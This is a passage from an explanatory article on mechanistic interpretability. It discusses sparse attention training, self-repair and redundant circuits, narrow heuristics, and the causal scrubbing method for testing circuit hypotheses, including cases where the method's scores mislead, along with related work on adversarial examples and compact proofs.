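Other researchers directly reduce the number of small contributions. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo with an on–off gate on every attention connection. The training penalises open gates as long as the model's loss stays near a target. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo 0.44%.

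The targets allowed the loss to rise slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 nats for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo. In the theory section's example, a thousand noisy components would have an effect of about the same size, so a nearly unchanged loss does not show whether the removed connections helped or harmed the model.

Task circuits also shrank. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges, depending on the task, to keep 90% of the preference for the right answer. On one prompt that required copying a letter, GPT-2's circuit fell from 61 heads to 9. Draye and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model.

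They also studied how attention carries one feature's influence to another, using transcoder features from GPT-2. Accounting for 90% of the average link between features took 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs (connections between two positions within one head) and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. The sparse model had about 450 times fewer open connections overall, so the number of pairs needed to account for a link fell much less than the number available.

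Part of the dense model's tail of small contributions comes from the usual attention softmax, which gives every available position a weight above zero. At least a little information therefore passes between every pair of positions, even if nothing is in superposition, whereas a closed gate blocks it completely. Tiny attention contributions do not by themselves show interference.

The original models did use their small connections. Draye and colleagues note that performance breaks down if researchers cap the number of connections after training. The gated models had time to adapt, so other parts could take over from the connections that closed. A model can therefore depend on many small connections that an equally good model would not need.

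Gao and colleagues applied the idea to weights, in the weight-sparse transformers described in the previous section. Oskin reports that they found circuits small enough to reverse-engineer and verified that these were both necessary and sufficient, but that the models lost some capability. Forcing weights to zero can remove both interference and useful rules, so smaller circuits alone don't show which of the two made up the tail of small contributions. Drori's result also raises doubt about whether the models use such circuits at all.

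### Backups that hide a component's importance

A small effect can also come from redundancy. Suppose two heads can each raise the right token's score by 4, but the second becomes active only when the first fails. Removing either alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 4. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would put both in the tail, although the model needs one of them.

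Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it appears in many language models. Elimadi lists two known causes. First, removing a component shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation step scales up what is left. Second, later components that normally erase part of that component's output have less to erase.

Self-repair was large in Oskin's baseline model. If contributions simply added up, removing the components that contributed most to the token's score should have lowered it by the sum of their contributions. The actual drop was 42% of that sum for four components, 50% for 16 and 47% for 64. In the four models that Oskin checked, 11% to 28% of predictions changed when a few components were removed and changed back when more were removed.

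Several different sets of components could often produce the same answer. When Oskin started the search for a small working set from random components instead of the top-ranked ones, it succeeded almost as often (85% against 89%) and found sets of about the same size. On average, the sets from the two searches shared 31% of the components that appeared in either one, and a fifth of the pairs of sets had no components in common.

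Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the same for connections between heads and MLP blocks. They studied a copying task in which a model sees "A B C D", then later "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency and added a mixed set as a control. Using an algorithm that deletes connections that have little effect, they extracted three circuits for each set in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

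Even repeated extractions on the same band returned different edges, though the circuits did the same job. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Many of a circuit's other edges were therefore included because the algorithm had to choose between interchangeable routes, so the number of edges overstates how many distinct things the model does.

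How researchers test a circuit can also distort its apparent size. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the circuit's edges with a common shortcut that keeps every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. The shortcut raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit that seems to work with a few hundred edges may rely on many more.

As with the weights of the one-layer model, ablating a group does more damage than expected from ablating its members separately if they are redundant, and less if they cancel. Ablating groups can distinguish redundancy from cancelling interference, as long as the groups contain the backups. Elimadi looked for backups, but only in circuits of 10 to 14 heads and MLP blocks with faithfulness far below 85%, so that test can't explain the thousands of extra edges at 95% faithfulness.

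Redundancy also cannot explain all of the small contributions. Oskin's count of 23,971 components comes from measuring direct effects in the intact model, where no ablation has triggered repair.

### Many narrow rules

The tail might also consist of many specific rules that each make a small but real contribution. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues proposed that language models do arithmetic this way, using a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that respond to simple numerical patterns, such as a number within a certain range, and promote matching answers. Together, these heuristics explained most of the models' accuracy.

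In 47 + 35, for example, one neuron might favour answers in the eighties and another might favour answers that end in 2. Neither computes the sum, but both support 82. Each also promotes many wrong answers, so a researcher who looked at only one of the neurons could easily mistake its output for interference.

Oskin's results give some support to a similar picture for ordinary text. Across 1.5 million predictions, about 48% of the baseline's components mainly promoted a coherent group of tokens, usually a grammatical one such as first names, units of measurement or negated auxiliary verbs. Deleting components that supplied less than 5% of a token's score still lowered that score by about a third of a point, so small contributors of this kind have a function that can be described. The result is weaker evidence about the rest of the tail, because Oskin named components from the predictions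 to which they contributed most.

Oskin also reports that in GPT-2, 72% of the components in the signed counts appeared for only one of about 100 predictions. This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems, because drawing 77 components at random for each prediction would have given about 92%. Components therefore recur more often than they would by chance, which suggests some shared machinery alongside the specialised parts.

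The copying experiment tests the idea more directly. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rarer tokens were consistently larger, but that the extra edges helped across all the frequency bands. If rare tokens needed extra rules of their own, their circuits would also be larger, but the extra edges should help mainly with those tokens. Their method could detect specialisation, since it found different circuits that did different jobs in small transformers trained to switch between copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer.

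This counts against narrow rules in the connections between whole components, at least for copying. It doesn't rule them out inside a component, because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons and a single edge can carry the output of many rules at once. Copying is also unusually uniform, since one procedure works for every token. Arithmetic and ordinary prose allow for many more special cases.

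## Testing circuit hypotheses: missed computation and tolerated error

Researchers need more than a count of components to tell whether the small ones compute anything useful. A more direct test is to write down what they think each part of a network does, scramble everything else and measure how much worse the predictions get. If the predictions get worse, researchers can look for what they left out, add it to the description and test again.

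*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out a systematic way to do this. Redwood's researchers applied the method to a small language model and to a network that checks parentheses. In both studies, they recorded how the remainder changed each time they revised their explanation.

### Swapping whatever should not matter

Causal scrubbing starts from a diagram of the supposed computation, with each node matched to a part of the network. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and researchers think one component computes only whether the first number is at least 3. On an input that starts with 5, they should be able to replace the component's activation with its activation on any other input whose first number is at least 3. If a component has no role in the hypothesis, they can take its activation from any input.

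The method works backwards from the output and makes every swap that the hypothesis allows. One head may feed several later ones, so researchers first copy the network into a tree in which each path can receive its own input. They then average the loss over many random draws. If the hypothesis is correct and complete, the average loss should stay the same.

Researchers also have to decide whether to take all the irrelevant activations from one other input or each from a different input. Using different inputs usually makes the test stricter, but it can also make a bad explanation look better.

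### What the induction heads were using

Induction is the copying behaviour in which a model predicts "B" after "A" because "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The standard explanation involves two layers. In the first, a "previous-token head" marks each position with the token before it. In the second, an induction head at the later "A" attends to a position marked "A" and copies the token there, "B". An attention head has three inputs: queries (what the current position looks for), keys (what earlier positions offer as a match) and values (what the head copies).

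Redwood Research tested this explanation on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used text ending in tokens after which induction tends to predict better than simple statistics about token pairs. The model's loss on this text was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the output of the two induction heads with their output on unrelated text. The hypotheses had to account for this increase of 0.053.

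The table shows how much of the gap each hypothesis recovered when the researchers scrambled the irrelevant inputs to only the queries, keys or values, and when they scrambled them for all three at once.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
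| Adds the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Describes three of those heads by a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard explanation accounted for only 35% of the gap. One reason is that many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation predictably. The researchers suspected that the induction heads had learned to use this altered representation. They restored the first-layer heads' effect on nearby tokens but took the attention patterns from unrelated text, so the patterns carried no information about the right answer. This raised the share of the gap explained to 62%.

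Letting the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens then raised the score to 76%. If the text contains "X A B" and later "X A", two matching tokens are better evidence for "B" than one.

Three first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token. An average attention pattern does not show this, because the copies are in different places in each text. When the researchers left these three heads and the previous-token head intact, they recovered 91%, but the resulting hypothesis no longer described what the four heads were doing.

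The researchers then made the hypothesis more specific. In the first layer, every copy of a token has the same embedding, so attending to an earlier copy should produce roughly the same output as attending to the current one. They split each of the three heads' outputs into the output the head would produce if it attended only to the current token, plus an error term, and then resampled the error. The query score fell only from 98% to 97%, so this error was small enough to leave out. The total score fell further, to 86%, mainly because the hypothesis again assumed that the previous-token head behaved regularly.

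That head does behave differently after the words "a" and "an", at full stops, and around quotation marks that the model stores as two tokens. A rough rule that sorted positions into typical and atypical recovered another three points, for a total of 89%. The researchers quote this figure in their introduction, but the hypothesis behind it appears only in an appendix. They say the rule is clearly somewhat wrong, since it treats quite different exceptions as interchangeable.

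The later hypotheses therefore recovered 54 of the 65 points that the standard explanation missed. Most of what it missed was computation rather than interference, and people could describe that computation once they looked for it.

The last 11 points, about 0.006 in loss, are still unclassified. They may come from more exceptions like those of the previous-token head. Some may also come from the swaps, which combine activations from two different texts and can break corrections that normally cancel an error. Pure noise is an unlikely cause, because resampling it should not have raised the average loss. Replacing the same remainder with its average value would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

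The percentages also depend on the choice of text and baseline. The scores were lower on ordinary text than on the selected tokens. The 0.053 covers only the effect of two heads, so a more damaged baseline would have raised every score.

### A score of 72% that is worse than guessing

The parenthesis checker shows even more clearly that loss recovered does not measure how much of a network researchers understand. The checker is a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, with 99.99% accuracy on random strings.

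Redwood's researchers thought that the model checked whether a string had as many opening parentheses as closing ones and whether, reading from the right, the opening ones ever outnumbered the closing ones. Their hypothesis assigned these checks to three heads and recovered 88% of the loss. When they added that two of the heads also check whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis, the recovered loss rose to 93%.

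No one could have told from the 88% that the description of those two heads was incomplete. Most strings that pass the count check also begin with an opening parenthesis, so swaps based on the simpler description rarely did much damage. A hypothesis can therefore score well by naming a property that is only correlated with the real one.

The researchers then specified how the heads computed their results. The combined hypothesis recovered 72%, with a loss of 1.22. But only 26% of the strings were balanced, and assigning every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have given a lower loss of 0.573. The table adds a second set of percentages that use this constant guess as the baseline.

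| Prediction | Loss | Recovered, against shuffled answers | Recovered, against the constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Three heads, with the opening check | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 0% |
| Most detailed hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | −651% |

For the baseline, Redwood's researchers shuffled the network's answers among the strings, which gave a loss of 4.30. The network is extremely confident, so each wrong answer had a loss of about 11 nats. Against such a high baseline loss, even a constant guess recovers 87% of the loss.

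The detailed hypothesis still has some value. The scrubbed network was right on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss was high because it remained very confident when it was wrong. The researchers later acknowledged the comparison with the constant guess and said they expected the scrubbed network to do much better if someone rescaled its confidence. They had chosen shuffled answers as the baseline because they wanted to explain the network's answers, including its confidence in them. That aim is reasonable, but it means that a score of 72% doesn't show that the hypothesis provides 72% of a full explanation.

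### One neuron that squares two numbers

Causal scrubbing also has a way to handle interference, which the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* illustrates with a single neuron. The task is to add up the squares of two independent inputs, each multiplied by a fixed number:

y = ax₁² + bx₂²

The network has only one neuron, which squares a mixture of the inputs. With u and v for the neuron's weights and k for a constant, its output is

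(ux₁ + vx₂)² + k = u²x₁² + v²x₂² + 2uvx₁x₂ + k

The task needs only the two squared terms. The product 2uvx₁x₂ is interference, which appears only when both inputs are active. The hypothesis is that the squared terms explain the performance and the product is noise. To test it, researchers keep the squared terms from the real example and take the product from another example chosen at random.

For example, suppose a, b, u and v are all 1 and k is 0. Each input is zero on 90% of examples and otherwise √10 or −√10, so its variance is 1. Both inputs are active on 1% of examples, where the product term is ±20 and the squared error is 400, so the average loss is 4. Devoting the neuron to one input and predicting the average for the other would give a loss of 9, so sharing the neuron is worthwhile.

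When researchers resample the product, errors of 20 still occur on 1% of examples, but those examples are now random. The average loss is still 4, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though it doesn't predict which examples the network gets wrong.

This works only if the error has no useful relation to the rest of the computation. The next table compares the neuron with two variations. In one, the correct answer also includes 2x₁x₂, so the product is part of the task. In the other, a second component subtracts half of the product, and researchers resample the product but not this correction.

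| Role of the product | Intact | Product deleted | Product resampled | Two halves resampled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Part of the task | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Noise, half corrected elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

If the product is useful or the network partly corrects for it, resampling raises the loss. The researchers would then see a remainder and have to include the missing relation in their explanation. In the third row, they would have to mention the correction, or at least resample it together with the error.

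The last column shows how the method can go wrong. Someone could write the noise as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂ and resample each half from a different example. The halves would no longer rise and fall together, so they would partly average out and the loss would drop from 4 to 2. Ten equal pieces would bring it down to 0.4. The explanation would then seem to perform better than the network it explains, and this lower loss could hide an omission elsewhere. For example, if the two-half version also left out computation whose omission adds 2 units of loss, the total would return to 4 and the score would be 100%.

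Resampling the pieces separately has the opposite effect when they normally cancel each other out. So for a tail of hundreds of components, the same hypothesis could look better or worse than it is, depending on how researchers group them.

Redwood's researchers encountered this problem with the parenthesis checker. One head checks up to 40 positions for any sign of imbalance. When they resampled its input separately at each position, at least one draw often carried a stray sign of imbalance, and the hypothesis recovered only 77%. They then split the input at each position into four pieces and resampled each piece separately. This more specific hypothesis should have been harder to satisfy, but the score rose to 84% because mixing pieces from different strings diluted the stray signs. They concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

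### Cheap noise and expensive features

If the one-neuron example had 100 inputs instead of two, squaring the mixture would give 100 squared terms and 4,950 products. Researchers can shorten the explanation by putting all the products into a single error term, but they still have to list the 100 squared terms, even though one neuron computes them all.

The same thing happens in a real layer. To separate its features, researchers would copy the neurons that each feature needs and treat each copy as serving only that feature. A layer of 1,000 neurons that computes 10,000 features, each using 50 neurons, would become 500,000 copies plus an error term. This explanation is as large as a network in which every feature has its own neurons. The appendix acknowledges this and adds that it is hard to see how to avoid it.

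Interference can therefore justify leaving out the unwanted products, but the rest of the explanation may still be large. Turner, Wu and Batson had the same problem in their one-layer model, where far more of the virtual weights were useful than they had hoped.

The method also can't find the features. Researchers have to propose them first, and a successful test shows that the network doesn't use those features in any more complicated way that affects its average loss.

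### Matching the loss or matching the outputs

Researchers disagree about how much of the remainder an explanation has to reproduce. Redwood's researchers usually compared the average loss before and after scrubbing, rather than the outputs themselves, because some of a network's behaviour may be noise that nobody needs to explain. For instance, a randomly initialised network does nothing of interest, but its outputs depend on all of its weights, so an explanation would have to describe every weight to match them.

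Average loss also suits a common purpose of interpretability, which is to learn why a model performs well in order to predict whether it will keep doing so on new data. This requires finding the mechanism responsible, and knowing which examples happen to suffer from random interference adds little.

A reader of *Causal scrubbing* objected that very different functions can have the same average loss. Suppose a network has learned sin(x), but researchers test it on data where the correct answer is always 0. A hypothesis that turned its output into cos(x) would have the same average squared error and so recover 100% of the loss, although comparing the outputs would reveal the mistake.

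One reply was that researchers can choose a measure that fits their question, such as the distance from sin(x). Another was that matching outputs isn't sufficient either. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) with three components, an explanation that includes only one sin(x) component matches every output but omits the other two components. Real circuits can contain such components, including the backup heads involved in self-repair.

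In 2023, another group showed that errors can easily cancel in the average. They tested causal scrubbing on artificial computations whose workings they knew. The method often worked well. For example, when they proposed 24 different orders in which a program might add four digits, the loss rose with the number of wrong steps in the proposed order. But the method also accepted some false hypotheses.

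In the simplest case, each input is a pair of bits, and the correct answer is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. The program returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. The false hypothesis is that the program returns the second bit. Under this hypothesis, researchers may swap any two inputs that share a second bit.

| Input | Correct answer | Program's output | Error, intact | Average error, scrubbed |
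|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The average error is 1/2 both times, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. The swaps raise the error on two of the inputs and lower it by the same amount on the other two.

This program does no better than chance, but the group found a similar case in a program that does better. It adds up a list of digits whose last entry is 1 or −1, and then adds 2 by mistake. Its average error is 2, compared with 6 for random answers. Under the false hypothesis that it ignores the last entry, the average error is still 2, because the error falls to 0 on a quarter of the draws, rises to 4 on another quarter and stays at 2 on the rest.

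Such cancellation can happen only when a network makes errors that a swap could reduce. The parenthesis checker makes almost no errors, so swaps can only make it worse, which is one advantage of using it as a test case. Cancellation is a more serious concern for language models, which always have a substantial loss on ordinary text because nobody can predict it perfectly. The group recommended looking at the loss on individual inputs as well as the average.

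That would catch the false hypothesis about the bits, but it would also penalize harmless noise. In the example of the neuron with two inputs, resampling the product leaves the average loss at 4 but moves the errors to other examples, so the loss on an individual example changes by 7.9 on average. A test that requires each example to keep its loss would therefore reject the correct hypothesis that the product is noise.

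### Looking for the worst allowed swaps

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* suggests having an adversary look for details that change the predicted loss when added to the hypothesis. Each added detail rules out some of the swaps. If the original hypothesis was right, all the swaps were harmless, so ruling some out should not change the predicted loss.

This distinguishes the two examples that the other measures fail to separate. For the pairs of bits, the adversary could allow swaps between 00 and 10 but forbid those between 01 and 11, which had been hiding the damage. The average error then rises from 1/2 to 3/4. For the neuron, the average stays at 4 whichever swaps the adversary allows. The squared terms are already correct, so the loss depends only on how often the product is large, and swapping the product within any group of examples only moves the errors from one example to another.

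The adversary can also require researchers to resample certain pieces together. This would undo the trick of splitting the noise in half and lower the parenthesis hypothesis from 84% back to 77%.

The method is unfinished. An adversary may want to describe the network by a different but equivalent diagram, and the appendix gives no general way to combine two diagrams that don't fit together. The paper also suggests that there may be no efficient procedure for rejecting every false explanation. But the method defines "noise" more precisely than a single average does. The tail is noise for a task if researchers can swap it between inputs, in any grouping, without changing the average loss.

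### When noise on average is a problem

All of these tests draw their examples from a fixed collection of data. Whether researchers can ignore interference also depends on how they want to use an explanation. Olah and colleagues think researchers can quite likely ignore it for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Training isn't expected to favour interference weights, so these weights are unlikely to encode the goals a model has learned.

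They are not fully convinced, and write that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". A weaker version in which interference matters for alignment, but much less than the real weights do, seems safer to them. They also suggest that understanding a model's weights globally, instead of one example at a time, may depend on the answer.

One reason to doubt their argument is that it concerns why a connection exists, whereas safety also depends on what the connection does. An accidental connection can still affect a model's behaviour in an unusual situation. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues) also disputes that the overlaps in large language models are random. It reports that features with several seemingly unrelated meanings transfer between models with different architectures and training, and that these shared associations systematically influence behaviour. Some of this agreement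 between models may reflect real patterns in the training data, as with the overlap between "December" and "Christmas". Whether or not it does, researchers could not treat such associations as independent noise.

Olah and colleagues make an exception for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They mention the hypothesis that interference is one of the causes of adversarial examples. Interference terms usually cancel in large part, but an attacker could look for features whose terms all have the same sign.

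Experiments give this idea some support. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that changing the amount of superposition in toy networks changed how well they withstood attacks, and also tests the relationship in ResNet18, an image classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks exploit how a network arranges its overlapping features. Their toy classifiers were more robust without superposition. Correlations in the data also led separately trained networks to arrange their features similarly, so an attack on one could work on another. An explanation of such failures should therefore include the interference.

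Mathematical proofs about a network's performance face the same difficulty even without an attacker. A proof that doesn't track the exact errors has to allow for the worst way they could combine, even though interference terms usually cancel. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Checking every input gave the true average accuracy of 99.9%. A much shorter proof that used some knowledge of the mechanism guaranteed 95%, and even shorter proofs guaranteed 70% or less.

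In one of the shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices that the network multiplies together. Each simplification introduced a small error, and the errors hardly built up in the actual network. But the proof had to allow for the worst case, in which the total error was orders of magnitude larger, so its guarantee was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest replacing strict proofs with arguments about what typically happens.
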